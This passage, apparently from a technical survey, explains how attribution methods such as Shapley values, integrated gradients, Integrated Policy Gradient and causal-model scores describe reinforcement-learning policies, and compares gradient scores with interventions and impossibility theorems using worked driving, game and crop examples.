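To explain the outcome, Beechey and colleagues hide features from the policy at one junction, let it act normally everywhere else, and calculate its expected return. Without either clue at the second junction, the car guesses and expects a return of 4. Either clue raises this to 9, and the two clues share the difference of 5. To explain a prediction, they hide features from an observer who estimates the return while the car drives as usual. Without either clue, the observer estimates 8.5, the average over the two junctions. At the first junction, seeing either clue lowers the estimate to 8, so each scores −0.25, although neither affects the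 return there. The gradient of a value network, such as the value map for Enduro, also explains a prediction.

The prediction and outcome scores in SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) differ just as much in games. In noughts and crosses between perfect players, every position leads to a draw, so no square helps to predict the result and all the prediction scores are zero. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the opponent's two marks have the highest outcome scores, because the agent might fail to block if it couldn't see them. In a small version of Mastermind, a clue that one letter is correctly placed helps the agent choose its next guess and improves its return. The same clue has a negative prediction score, because it leaves two possible codes where a different clue would have left only one.

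SVERL takes a lot of computation because exact Shapley values require every subset of the features. Beechey and colleagues computed them for a Minesweeper board with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, which they describe as near the limit of what is feasible. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains networks to estimate the values instead. The values for outcomes are the hardest to estimate because each combination of a state and a subset of hidden features defines a slightly different policy with its own expected return. The paper uses a single value network that takes the state and the subset as additional inputs.

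### Dividing a return among steps and agents

IG can divide a predicted return among the steps that led to it. RUDDER, a method that Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2018, does this to help agents learn from delayed rewards. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward only at the end of its route. RUDDER trains a network to predict the total from the whole sequence of states and actions, and then attributes the prediction to the sequence. If IG supplies the attributions, adding up the scores of the features at step t gives that step's contribution c_t, and by completeness

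Σ_t c_t = predicted return for the sequence − predicted return for the baseline

The robot can then receive c_t as its reward at step t, so it learns sooner which steps helped. But the contributions describe the prediction network, so a step that only signals success can get credit along with the steps that cause it.

*Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* replaces RUDDER's zero baseline and straight line with the agent's actual trajectory. The aim is to train teams whose members share one reward. A central network estimates a Q-value for the whole team from the observations and actions of all its members, written together as x_t. The baseline is the end of the episode, x_T, where the Q-value is zero because no reward is left to earn. The path goes back from there through every step to the present, with a straight line between neighbouring steps. The team's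 Q-value is then a sum of differences:

Q(x_t) = [Q(x_t) − Q(x_{t+1})] + [Q(x_{t+1}) − Q(x_{t+2})] + … + [Q(x_{T−1}) − Q(x_T)]

Completeness applies to each bracket, so the scores from all the short lines add up to Q(x_t). Each agent's share is the sum of the scores for its own observations and actions, and this share is the training target for that agent's Q-network.

In StarCraft II battles with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, the method's median win rate over 12 training runs was 85%, compared with 16% for the best of the four earlier methods. On the easiest map, with three soldiers on each side, it won 95%, while three of the earlier methods won 100%. These results show that the shares are useful for training, but they could still be wrong about what each unit contributed.

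The order of later events can strongly affect how credit is shared. Suppose the team's Q-value is the product of two soldiers' health, both are at full health now, and both die before the end. Along a straight line to the end state, each soldier gets half the credit. If the first soldier dies before the second has lost any health, the first gets all the credit along the actual trajectory, because the product is already zero when the second soldier's health falls. A feature that stays constant for the rest of the episode scores zero, however much the Q-value depends on it. Following the trajectory avoids the long line to an all-zero input, but the points between neighbouring steps are still mixtures, in which an agent may be half attacking and half retreating.

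### Integrating towards an expected reward

Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), which Li and colleagues developed for language models, attributes an expected reward without a network that predicts it. The reward can be as simple as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because a correctness check has no useful derivative, IPG differentiates the probability of each sampled answer instead.

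Let h stand for the activations at some layer of the model, and let J(h) be the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible trajectories τ of their probability times their reward:

J(h) = Σ_τ P(τ; h) · R(τ)

Only the probabilities depend on h. The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

∂J/∂h_i = Σ_τ P(τ; h) · R(τ) · ∂log P(τ; h)/∂h_i = E[R(τ) · Σ_t ∂log π(a_t|s_t; h)/∂h_i]

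The last step works because the logarithm turns the product of probabilities along a trajectory into a sum, and the environment's probabilities don't depend on h once the actions are given. For a language model, the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. A program can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling answers, checking them, and backpropagating only through the model.

Subtracting the average reward from R(τ) gives the advantage. The subtraction leaves the expectation unchanged, because the action probabilities always sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to 0. It also makes the estimate less noisy, and an answer then counts in favour of the activations behind it only if it is better than average.

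IPG then applies the IG formula with J as the output. As h(α) = h' + α(h − h') moves from a baseline h' to the actual activations, the score of component i is

IPG_i = (h_i − h'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂J/∂h_i dα

with the gradient taken at h(α). The proof of completeness carries over, which gives IPG the same sum property: the scores add up to J(h) − J(h'), the difference between the model's expected reward and its expected reward with the baseline activations, which Li and colleagues set to zero.

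This proof requires new samples at each point on the path, drawn from the model with its activations set to h(α). Reusing samples from the unaltered model can bring saturation back. Suppose the braking policy makes one decision and gets a reward of 1 for braking. Its two features take the place of the activations, and the baseline is (0, 0). With new samples at each point, the expected scores sum to 0.935, the change in the probability of braking. If the program instead reuses actions and advantages from the policy at (0.9, 0.5), the expected scores sum to 0.12. Nearly all the reused samples are "brake", which has an advantage close to zero because its reward is barely above the average.

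Li and colleagues derive the sum property for new samples, but their formula for computing the scores doesn't specify which activations produce the samples. They also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers, which changes the scale of the scores. Their implementation uses 10 points on the path and groups of three or five answers, so the scores for a single question are probably noisy, though averaging over many questions reduces this.

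They tested the scores by intervening on the highest-ranked components. Some were single neurons, and others were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a few active features. Setting the top features to zero in a small mathematics model reduced its accuracy on a set of competition problems from 63.0% to 28.8%, while removing random features reduced it only to 59.8%. On a test of general instructions, removing the top features had no more effect than removing random ones.

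Amplifying the top neurons had smaller effects. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 82.4% to 84.6%. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 24.8% to 33.3%, compared with 26.8% when amplifying random neurons. On a 30-problem contest, the model solved six problems instead of three, but amplifying random neurons raised the number to five.

Li and colleagues also compared the rankings with direct interventions. They set random groups of neurons to zero while the model wrote its answers, and built a reference set from the groups whose removal did the most damage. Of the neurons that IPG ranked in the top 5% or so, 30% were in the reference set, compared with 9% for ordinary IG and 6% for a random choice. In a second model, which wrote answers of about 4,000 tokens on average, the overlap was 25% for IPG and 7% for IG. IPG's rankings clearly agreed with the interventions more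 than ordinary IG's did, but most of its top neurons were still missing from the reference set. The reference set is also rough, because it can include an unimportant neuron that shared a group with an important one.

IPG traces importance across time only by adding up a component's influence over all the steps of an answer. This can identify neurons that matter for the result, but it doesn't score the inputs and gives little basis for singling out the decisive step. When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in an answer has the same advantage, including tokens that made no difference.

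### Differentiating through the environment

IPG avoids differentiating the environment by sampling from it. With a differentiable simulator, the chain rule can instead follow an effect from an observation to an action, from the action to the next state, and so on. If the next state is s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) and the policy's action is a_t = μ(s_t), a small change in the state carries over to the next step by the factor

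ds_{t+1}/ds_t = ∂f/∂s_t + ∂f/∂a_t · ∂μ/∂s_t

The first term is the state's effect if the action stayed the same, and the second is its effect through the policy's response. With several state variables, the factor for each step is a matrix, and the effect over many steps is the product of these matrices.

A car that has drifted from the middle of its lane might steer back by a tenth of its offset at each step, which multiplies the offset by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. After 50 steps, the effect of an initial offset has shrunk to 0.9^50, or about 0.005, of its original size. A single-step heatmap would show the same steering slope of −0.1 at every step, whereas the gradient across steps shows that the policy corrects its errors. If the car steered the wrong way by the same amount, the factor would be 1.1 and the effect would grow 117-fold in 50 steps.

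Such products often vanish or explode over long episodes. A vanishing gradient can correctly show that an early change has little lasting effect, as with the car that corrects its errors. But it can also result from a saturated unit at a single step, where a larger change would have had a lasting effect. An exploding gradient soon implies effects that could not happen. For the car that steers the wrong way, it implies that an initial offset of one centimetre grows to 138 metres after 100 steps, but the car would have left the road long before then. The products of memory derivatives in a recurrent network have the same problem.

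Discrete events stop gradients from tracing importance across time steps, because many game rules, like a greedy choice between actions, have a slope of zero almost everywhere. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) show how misleading these zero slopes can be in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console, including its processor, memory and graphics chip, as software that gradients can flow through. Its memory and screen matched those of the reference emulator exactly on all 64 games they tested.

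The console's logic has almost no useful derivatives, so the researchers use surrogate gradients. The forward pass runs the console's exact logic, and the backward pass uses the derivative of a smoothed version. At a branch in the program, for example, the console either jumps or doesn't, but the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve between those two outcomes.

In a test on Space Invaders, where the joystick moves the player's cannon left and right, the plain gradient from the joystick to the screen was zero for every pixel. The joystick affects the screen by changing the column in which the console draws the cannon. That column is a whole number, so the derivative doesn't pass through it. A saliency map would have wrongly suggested that the joystick has no effect on the screen.

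To fix this, Maier and colleagues let the position take fractional values in the backward pass. A cannon at column 50.3 counts as 70% of a cannon at column 50 and 30% of one at column 51. The slope with respect to position is the difference between these two pictures, and it is nonzero only at the cannon's edges. The whole gradient then fell on the cannon. In the reverse direction, the gradient of "move the cannon right" was +35.7 for pushing right, −35.7 for pushing left, and zero for up and down. These values match the true controls.

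As Maier and colleagues state, their study explains the machine, not a learned agent. It had no policy in the loop and did not compare attribution methods. They also knew the wiring, so they could tell that the zero gradient was wrong and where to put the smoothing. With a trained policy and an unfamiliar simulator, a zero gradient could mean either that an input has no effect or that its effect passes through a discrete step. Rerunning the episode with the input changed, as in closed-loop tests on robots, would distinguish the two.

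## Is a gradient score a causal effect on the policy's output?

Rerunning an episode with a changed input tests the policy and its environment together. Experimenting on the policy network alone is much easier, because anyone with a copy can set its inputs to any values and read off the action probabilities. As Geiger, Lu and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), a network is a closed system under the experimenter's control, so the unobserved variables that complicate medical studies are not a problem.

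Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) show in *Neural Network Attributions* how to treat a network as a structural causal model. The inputs get their values from outside the network, and each unit computes its value from the layer before. Substituting each layer's equations into the next removes the hidden units and leaves the output as a function of the inputs alone. The braking policy's formula for π(brake) is already in this form. The network has no links between inputs, so do(x1 = 0) does not change the speed reading.

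### The case for a causal reading

For one particular input, the individual causal effect of an intervention is the output after it minus the output before it. If the intervention raises feature i by a small amount ε, then

∂F/∂x_i = limit as ε → 0 of [F(x with x_i + ε in place of x_i) − F(x)] / ε

The partial derivative is the limit of a difference quotient whose numerator is an individual causal effect, so it gives the effect per unit of intervention as the intervention shrinks to zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive this link, although they reject gradients as explanations.

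Geiger and colleagues substitute the same expression into the formula for integrated gradients, which turns the average slope in that formula into an average of limiting causal effects. Nearly all of these are effects in situations other than the actual one. For example, if the car to be explained has proximity 0.9 and speed 0.5, and the baseline is (0, 0), the small intervention at α = 0.2 acts on a car with proximity 0.18 and speed 0.1.

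Probes are small models that researchers train to read information from a network's internal units. Unlike gradient and integrated-gradient (IG) attribution, a probe can give a positive result for a unit that has no effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues construct a network that adds three numbers. One of its units holds the sum of the first two, so a probe can read that sum perfectly, but the unit's weight in the output is zero. The unit's gradient and IG scores are also zero, which is correct because changing the unit doesn't change the output.

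Sarpong and Commey take the opposite view. They classify all gradient-based methods as associational and say the scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Much of this disagreement concerns what the intervention changes. Setting the network's proximity input requires no assumptions about the data. But placing a real obstacle in front of the car may also change the car's speed, and then the derivative with respect to proximity doesn't capture the total effect.

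An input can also affect the policy without being informative on its own. Suppose a distance sensor reads too high on hot days, and the policy uses a thermometer to correct the error. Temperature has no association with obstacles, but changing the thermometer reading changes the braking probability. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values for giving suppressors nonzero scores. The criticism is fair if the scores are supposed to show which measurements are associated with obstacles, but a nonzero score for the thermometer correctly describes what the policy responds to.

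Geiger and colleagues also caution that a single score can be correct without showing what a unit computes. Another of their networks adds four numbers, using one unit to hold the sum of the first two and another to hold the sum of the last two. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both units equal 7 and the output is 14, so IG correctly gives each unit a score of 7, even though the units compute different sums.

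Researchers can test what a unit does with an interchange intervention, which replaces the unit's value with the value it takes on a different input. Suppose a network is adding 1, 2 and 3, and one unit is thought to hold the sum of the first two. Replacing that unit's value with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6 should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A hypothesis about what the unit holds predicts the result of every such swap, so it is much easier to refute than a claim that the unit is important.

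### The case against, and average causal effects

Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that a gradient measures how much perturbing an input would change the output, but not which input was responsible for the output. Their example is F = x1·x2 at (5, 1000). The gradient is (1000, 5), so x1 scores far higher, but they say x2 contributes more to the output of 5,000.

Interventions don't clearly support that verdict. Setting either input to 0 removes the whole output, and halving either one halves the output. If the reference value is 1, setting x1 to 1 lowers the output by 4,000 and setting x2 to 1 lowers it by 4,995, so x2 has a slightly larger effect. As in the example of the two investments, gradients and larger changes can give different rankings of the inputs. Importance depends on the intervention, so this result doesn't make x2 the more important input.

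They also consider it misleading that a feature's IG score depends on the other inputs. For the same product with baseline (2, 2), the first input's score is about 3.5 at (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100), although the first input is 3 in both cases. But its causal effect also depends on the other input, since lowering the first input from 3 to 2 reduces the output by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second.

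Their alternative averages out this dependence. The average causal effect of setting feature i to the value v is

ACE_i(v) = E[F | do(x_i = v)] − average of E[F | do(x_i = u)] over all values u

The expectation averages over the other features as they vary in the data. When they have no better information, Chattopadhyay and colleagues take u to be uniformly distributed over the feature's range. If both features of the braking policy are uniform and independent, the average causal effects on the logit at (0.9, 0.5) are 1.5 for proximity and 0 for speed. These equal the expected-gradients scores with uniformly distributed baselines, because the logit is a sum of separate terms for the two features.

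Computing the expectation directly would mean setting the feature to v in every training example and running the network on all of them, again for each v. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead approximate the network by a second-order Taylor expansion around the average input μ, with v in place of the average of feature i:

E[F | do(x_i = v)] ≈ F(μ) + ½ Σ_j Σ_k (∂²F/∂x_j∂x_k at μ) · Cov(x_j, x_k)

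The first-order terms vanish because deviations from the average sum to zero. The covariances come from the training data, except those involving feature i, which are zero because the intervention holds that feature constant. The program evaluates the formula at several values of v, fits a polynomial through the results, and integrates the polynomial to get the average it subtracts. A shortcut for the second-derivative term cut the time per computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds for a network that classifies handwritten digits.

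The estimator assumes that the input features don't cause one another, though they may have common causes. If one feature caused another, setting the first would change the distribution of the second. Chattopadhyay and colleagues defend this assumption for images by noting that someone could paint over one part of a picture without changing the neighbouring pixels. The Taylor expansion also requires a smooth network, and ReLU networks aren't differentiable everywhere.

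The first assumption fails when a network's outputs become its later inputs. For such recurrent networks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues run the network forward after each intervention and compute the averages from the resulting sequences. They applied this to a model of aircraft landings, including a flight where a slippery runway had delayed braking. For that flight, the attributions for sideways acceleration showed strong effects from the preceding seven seconds, which matched the flight recorder's report. This method is closer to running a policy in closed loop, but the later inputs are the network's own forecasts, so the results depend on how well it predicts the flight.

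### Two inputs, either of which is enough

Suppose a car has two cameras, whose readings x1 and x2 each range from 0 (no pedestrian) to 1 (certainly a pedestrian). The braking score is F = min(x1 + x2, 1), so a reading of 1 from either camera is enough to give the maximum score. Here both cameras read 1, so the input is (1, 1) and F = 1.

Each gradient is 0 because the score is already at its cap. Setting one camera's reading to 0 also leaves the score at 1, because the other camera's reading is enough to reach the cap. The score falls to 0 only when both readings are set to 0. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each camera 0.5, because the sum of the readings, 2α, reaches the cap halfway along the path, so each slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the rest.

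The score of 0.5 is each camera's equal share of the joint change of 1, not the effect of any single-camera intervention at (1, 1). Removing one camera's reading has no effect while the other is present, and adding it to a blank input raises the output from 0 to 1. Any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry preservation must split the change equally, whatever path it takes.

A second policy, max(x1 + x2 − 1, 0), brakes only if both cameras see something. It also outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), and IG again gives each camera 0.5:

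| At (1, 1) | Either camera is enough | Both cameras are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each camera | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of setting one reading to 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Effect of setting both readings to 0 | −1 | −1 |
| IG score for each camera, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average causal effect of each reading being 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

An engineer who wants to know whether the car is safe with one broken camera needs the second row. The IG scores don't help, because they are the same for both policies. The gradients happen to give the right answer here, but they would also be zero for a single camera with a capped reading and no backup, like proximity in the braking policy.

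The average causal effects in the table assume that the readings are independent and evenly spread. They distinguish the policies, but they describe a camera's average effect across states, including those where the other camera sees nothing, so they don't predict the effect of removing a reading at (1, 1). The kink also affects the estimator. For the first policy, before fitting the polynomial, the Taylor formula gives 0.125 instead of 0.17 because the second derivatives are zero on both sides of the kink.

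Similar redundancy complicates an experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues. They trained a small recurrent network to classify sequences whose first three values were all near 1 or all near −1, followed by noise. IG gave positive scores to all three values, but the estimated average causal effect of the third was zero. To check, they replaced one value at a time with noise in a million test sequences. The network's answer changed 1,956 times for the first value, 9 times for the second and never for the third. They concluded that the network ignores the third value.

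But the first two values are usually enough to determine the class, so the third might matter only when they are missing. Replacing one value at a time can't rule this out, just as removing one camera's reading can't show that the camera is useless. Changing the third value after replacing the first two would show whether it matters then. Their method also scored the second value above the first, although adding noise to the first changed far more answers.

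An IG score equals the effect of an intervention on one feature in two cases. In the first, the baseline differs from the input only in that feature, so completeness gives the feature the entire change in output. This is why the baseline (0, 0.5) gave proximity a score of 0.863, the same as the drop caused by do(x1 = 0). In the second, the output is a sum of separate terms for each feature, as the braking policy's logit is. Setting proximity to 0 lowers the logit by 6, which is also proximity's IG score for the logit. The features interact in the probability, so its IG score with the baseline (0, 0) is 0.846, while the effect is 0.863.

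### What the impossibility theorem proves

Even when IG gives the exact effect of returning a feature to its baseline, its score may not indicate the effect of a smaller change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. A user might want to infer from attribution scores how the model would behave if a feature changed, for example whether the output would rise or fall. They show that for any attribution method that is both complete and linear, no rule for making this inference is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. Such methods include IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

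Two variants of the braking policy illustrate the argument. Both keep the speed term, but replace the proximity term with straight lines through the following points:

| Variant | Term at x1 = 0 | At x1 = 0.7 | At x1 = 0.9 | Slope at 0.9 | IG score for the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Falling | 0 | 8 | 6 | −10 | 6 |

Moving the obstacle back from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the first policy's logit by 2 and raises the second's by 2. Yet both policies have the same IG scores: 6 for proximity, because its term rises by 6 between the baseline and the input, and 1 for speed. Someone who sees only the scores therefore can't tell the two policies apart. If they predict "less braking" with probability p, they are right about the first policy with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. Their average accuracy across the two is always 1/2, the same as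 if they ignored the scores and tossed a coin.

The theorem requires a class of models in which two models can behave differently near the input but have the same scores, because differences elsewhere compensate. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't. In a linear model, a feature's slope is the same everywhere, so dividing its IG score by its distance from the baseline gives the slope, which predicts the effect of any change to that feature. The baseline must also be far enough from the input to leave room for the compensating differences. If the features don't interact, the effect of returning one feature to its baseline value can be read from its IG score.

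Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can reliably be used to answer questions about small enough changes, while IG and SHAP lack this guarantee. In the example, the gradients of 10 and −10 distinguish the two variants. But a gradient doesn't show how small the change must be. In the original braking policy at (0.9, 0.5), the gradient of zero correctly predicts the effect of moving the obstacle back to 0.5, but not beyond that.

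A gradient can also be correct everywhere and still be uninformative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives the example of piecewise constant functions, whose gradient is zero wherever it exists. A greedy agent's choice of action is such a function. The paper therefore distinguishes faithful explanations from informative ones, which must also narrow down the model's possible behavior more than the prediction alone does.

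IG satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from the resulting scores. Some accounts overstate this, such as Sarpong and Commey's description of the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. As a worst-case result, the theorem establishes that misleading pairs exist among the networks a user must consider, but not how often training produces them. Further knowledge about the policy can exclude these pairs. For example, if an engineer has established that the logit never falls as an obstacle gets closer, the falling variant is impossible, and moving the obstacle back cannot raise the logit.

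*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit on whether feature rankings can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. It presents this result as complementary to the earlier theorem, which restricts linear methods.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first stating exactly what the user wants to know. Their results cover local behaviour, identifying spurious features, and algorithmic recourse, which means advising someone what to change to get a different decision. They show that once the question is definite, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than more complex attribution methods. For the two variants, one run at x1 = 0.7 is enough. Testing 100 values of one feature takes 100 runs, but testing every combination of 100 values for three features would take a million.

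### When gradients and interventions agree

The theorem doesn't establish how well gradient scores predict the effects of interventions on ordinary trained networks. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) trained small transformers to forecast several related time series. They scored each past value by multiplying it by a modified gradient, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. They also shifted each input by one standard deviation and measured the average effect on the forecasts. The scores and the measured effects were highly correlated for both linear and nonlinear data, and matched more closely for linear data.

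This is encouraging, but the paper's text doesn't quantify the correlation, and the networks were forecasting models, not policies. The scores are also averages of absolute values over many samples, so the agreement concerns which inputs matter overall. A method can do well on that test and still fail to predict the effect of an intervention on one particular decision.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, gradients reveal causes in the data and not just in the network. For a model that has learned the true distribution of the next value Y given the past, an earlier value x_j is a direct cause of Y exactly when

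E[(∂ log p(Y | past)/∂x_j)²] > 0

The conditions are demanding. Hidden variables must not create misleading links between Y and values that don't cause it. All causes must act with a delay, and the input window must reach back far enough to include them. No effects may cancel each other out exactly. In simulations, the transformers identified more spurious causes as the number of hidden variables grew. On three real datasets with annotated causal graphs, a simplified transformer scored 0.87, 0.70 and 0.72 at separating causes from other variables, where 0.5 is chance.

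The theorem doesn't carry over directly to a policy's gradients. A policy learns to choose rewarding actions rather than to forecast the next observation, so its gradients need not reflect what causes events on the road. The comparison with one-standard-deviation shifts is more relevant because it tests how the network's output changes when its inputs change.

A Taylor expansion shows when to expect such agreement. If the output is smooth and an intervention changes feature i by δ, the effect is

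F(after) − F(before) = δ · ∂F/∂x_i + error, with |error| ≤ ½ · M · δ²

where M is the largest absolute second derivative with respect to that feature between the two values. Halving the size of the intervention therefore reduces the bound on the error to at most a quarter. The braking policy shows how the first-order estimate, the gradient times the change, performs for larger interventions:

| Start | Intervention | Logit: estimate | Logit: actual | Probability: estimate | Probability: actual |
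|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.17, 0.5) | Speed to 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.250 | −0.233 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | Speed to 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.018 | −0.029 |
| (0.3, 0.5) | Proximity to 0 | −3.6 | −3.6 | −0.503 | −0.713 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | Proximity to 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 | −0.863 |

In the first three rows, the logit estimate is exact, and the errors in the probability come only from the softmax's curvature. Estimating the new logit first and then converting it into a probability avoids these errors. In the last row, the logit estimate is wrong too, because the intervention crosses the kink at x1 = 0.5.

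A ReLU network's logits are linear within any region of inputs where no unit switches on or off, so a first-order estimate is exact there, even when several features change at once. In the two-camera policy where either camera is enough, the gradients at (0.3, 0.3) correctly predict that setting both readings to 0 lowers the output by 0.6. At (1, 1), the gradients predict no change from setting both to 0, but the output falls by 1. The linear regions can be very small in a large network, as the rapidly fluctuating derivatives in *SmoothGrad* suggest. Some features, such as a sensor that reports only whether a robot's foot is touching the ground, can't change by a small amount at all.

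A program can check whether an intervention stays within one region by running the network on the changed input and comparing which units are active, but that run already gives the true effect. The gradient is most useful when there are too many possible interventions to try, because it can be used to rank them and choose which to run first. This ranking may miss saturated features, so it is worth also running some low-ranked interventions.

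## What if the input features cause one another?

A partial derivative describes a change in one input while all the others stay fixed, but outside the network they may not stay fixed. Suppose a controller for a car going downhill reads the steepness of the road, s1, and the car's speed, s2, and applies a brake force of

a = 2·s1 + 3·s2

Steeper roads make the car faster:

s2 = 4·s1 + u

Here u stands for everything else that affects speed, such as the wind. The gradient for steepness is 2, which is the direct effect of steepness on the brake force. But if the road becomes steeper by one unit, the speed also rises by 4, so the total effect on the brake force is 2 + 3·4 = 14. The difference of 12 is the indirect effect through speed.

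No attribution computed from the policy alone can produce the 14, because the 4 is a fact about hills and cars. Records of past drives do contain the 4, but they don't show where it comes from. Suppose steepness has no effect on speed, and the steep roads in the area merely tend to have higher speed limits. The records could look exactly the same:

| Quantity for steepness | Steepness raises speed | Steep roads have higher limits |
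|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the policy | 2 | 2 |
| Rise in average brake force per unit of steepness, in the records | 14 | 14 |
| Total effect of making the road steeper | 14 | 2 |

Computing a total effect therefore takes a causal model of the features as well as the policy.

### Following a change through a causal model

Wang and colleagues, who used the crop-watering policy to separate actions from Q-values, build such a model and use it to explain single decisions.

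1. Draw the skeleton, a graph with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Arrows can run between features at the same step, from features to the action, and from one step to the next. The method assumes that the user already knows this graph.
2. Learn a function for each variable from recorded trajectories, by ordinary supervised learning. Each variable equals a function of its direct causes plus a noise term.
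3. Recover the noise at the step in question by subtracting each function's prediction from the recorded value.
4. Raise one feature by a small amount δ, keep the noise as it was, and recompute everything downstream, including the action.
5. Divide the absolute change in the action by δ, and average the results for an increase and a decrease.

If the downhill car has s1 = 1 and s2 = 5, then u = 1 and the brake force is 17. Raising s1 to 1.1 raises s2 to 4.4 + 1 = 5.4 and the brake force to 18.4. The score is 1.4/0.1 = 14.

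Keeping the noise fixed means asking what would have happened on the same day with the same wind. This matters when effects are nonlinear, as in a three-feature toy policy that Wang and colleagues use to test their method. Its action contains the terms s1 − 2·s2², where s2 = 2·s1 + u and u is the noise. With their values of s1 = 0.5 and u = −0.14, the direct effect of s1 is +1 per unit, but the total effect of a small change is −5.88 per unit. Step 5 takes the absolute value, so the score is 5.88 and doesn't show that the sign reversed.

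Wang and colleagues score earlier features and actions by chaining copies of the model, one for each time step, assuming that the same equations hold at every time step. A change at an early step then passes through the copies to the current action.

The method learns the function for the action from data, along with its other functions. When the policy itself is available, using it directly is safer, because scores computed from the learned function also reflect errors in imitating the policy.

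### Crops, braking and Blackjack

In the irrigation example, the policy observes humidity, crop weight and solar radiation. Wang and colleagues' method gives humidity a higher score than saliency does, and they explain the difference by the path from humidity through crop weight to irrigation. But this path is weak under their published equations. On the day they analyse, the direct effect of humidity on irrigation is about −0.60 per unit, while the path through that day's crop weight contributes at most about 0.07 in either direction. The method's score for rainfall is more useful. The policy doesn't observe rain, so saliency can't score it, but rain affects irrigation by raising humidity.

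The collision example has a car that must reach an endpoint as quickly as possible and stop there. Its state contains its velocity, the distance travelled and the distance remaining. The policy accelerates fully until the remaining distance falls to a critical value, and then brakes fully. (The printed formula appears to have its inequality reversed, but the accompanying description is clear.)

Saliency gives the distance travelled a score of zero throughout, because the policy uses only the distance remaining. Wang and colleagues draw an arrow from distance travelled to distance remaining, and their scores for both peak at 0.502 around when the car starts to brake.

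Each answer is correct for a different intervention. Corrupting the reading of distance travelled would not change the action, so zero is the right score for someone worried about that sensor. Moving the car forward would change both distances and could trigger the brakes. The size of the peak means little by itself because it depends on δ. The action can only flip between two values, so the score is a fixed jump divided by δ, and a larger δ gives a lower peak that lasts for more steps.

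Blackjack has the same problem with discrete actions. The player sees the total of their hand, whether they hold a usable ace, and the dealer's card, and then draws or sticks. Adding one point to the hand usually doesn't change the choice, so the hand scores zero at most steps, even though it is crucial. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure how much the Q-value changes. They recommend this second measure only as a supplement, because some features, like the pests in the crop example, affect the Q-value but not the action.

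In blackjack, the recovered noise represents the luck of the draw. If the hand has one more point at an early step and the same cards follow, the final hand also has one more point. The Q-value scores for the hand are therefore about the same at every earlier step, while among past actions, more recent ones have higher scores.

Using a causal model can make little difference to the scores. In Lunar Lander, their most complex test, its scores for current features differed from saliency scores only for the craft's position and angle, which also influence whether its legs touch the ground. The other features affect the action only directly, so the two methods agree on them.

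Wang and colleagues judge these results mainly by whether they make sense for each task, and leave benchmarks to future work. They also expect difficulties with images, which have too many features and too complex interactions for the models they used.

### Is saliency only associational?

Wang and colleagues' formula for saliency compares the recorded action with the policy's action when one feature is higher by δ and all the others keep their recorded values. Changing a policy's input and reading its output is an intervention on the policy, so the formula doesn't support their claim that saliency methods are associational and measure correlations between features and actions. Once every input has a definite value, it makes no difference whether someone observed those values or set them, because the policy's action depends only on its inputs and perhaps a random draw.

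They also argue that associational methods can't answer questions about an individual case. But saliency keeps the other features at their values from that step, so its result is specific to that decision. Their method does add something when a policy draws its action at random, because it can keep the same draw while changing the feature.

An associational score for steepness would be the 14 from the driving records, which stays the same even when steepness has no effect on speed. Saliency gives the direct effect, 2, in both cases. Wang and colleagues themselves say that associational measures capture only direct effects, while theirs captures total effects. That description is more accurate than the label "associational". Sarpong and Commey use the same label, yet they describe replacing a model's absent features with reference values as a hard intervention.

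### Intervening on the model or on the world

Research on Shapley values has had a similar dispute, over how to fill in the features that the calculation treats as unknown. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers that a user enters into the model. Normally the two are equal, but a user can enter any number without changing the object. Intervening on some of the entered numbers therefore leaves the others with their usual joint distribution:

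E[output | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

Here X_T is the set of inputs that the user fixes. The formula needs no knowledge of how the true features affect one another.

The alternative is to fill in the missing features according to their correlation with the known ones. Janzing and colleagues show that this can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, and that in the data the two are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Filling in by correlation gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.25. Filling in without regard to correlation gives x1 the full 0.5 and x2 nothing.

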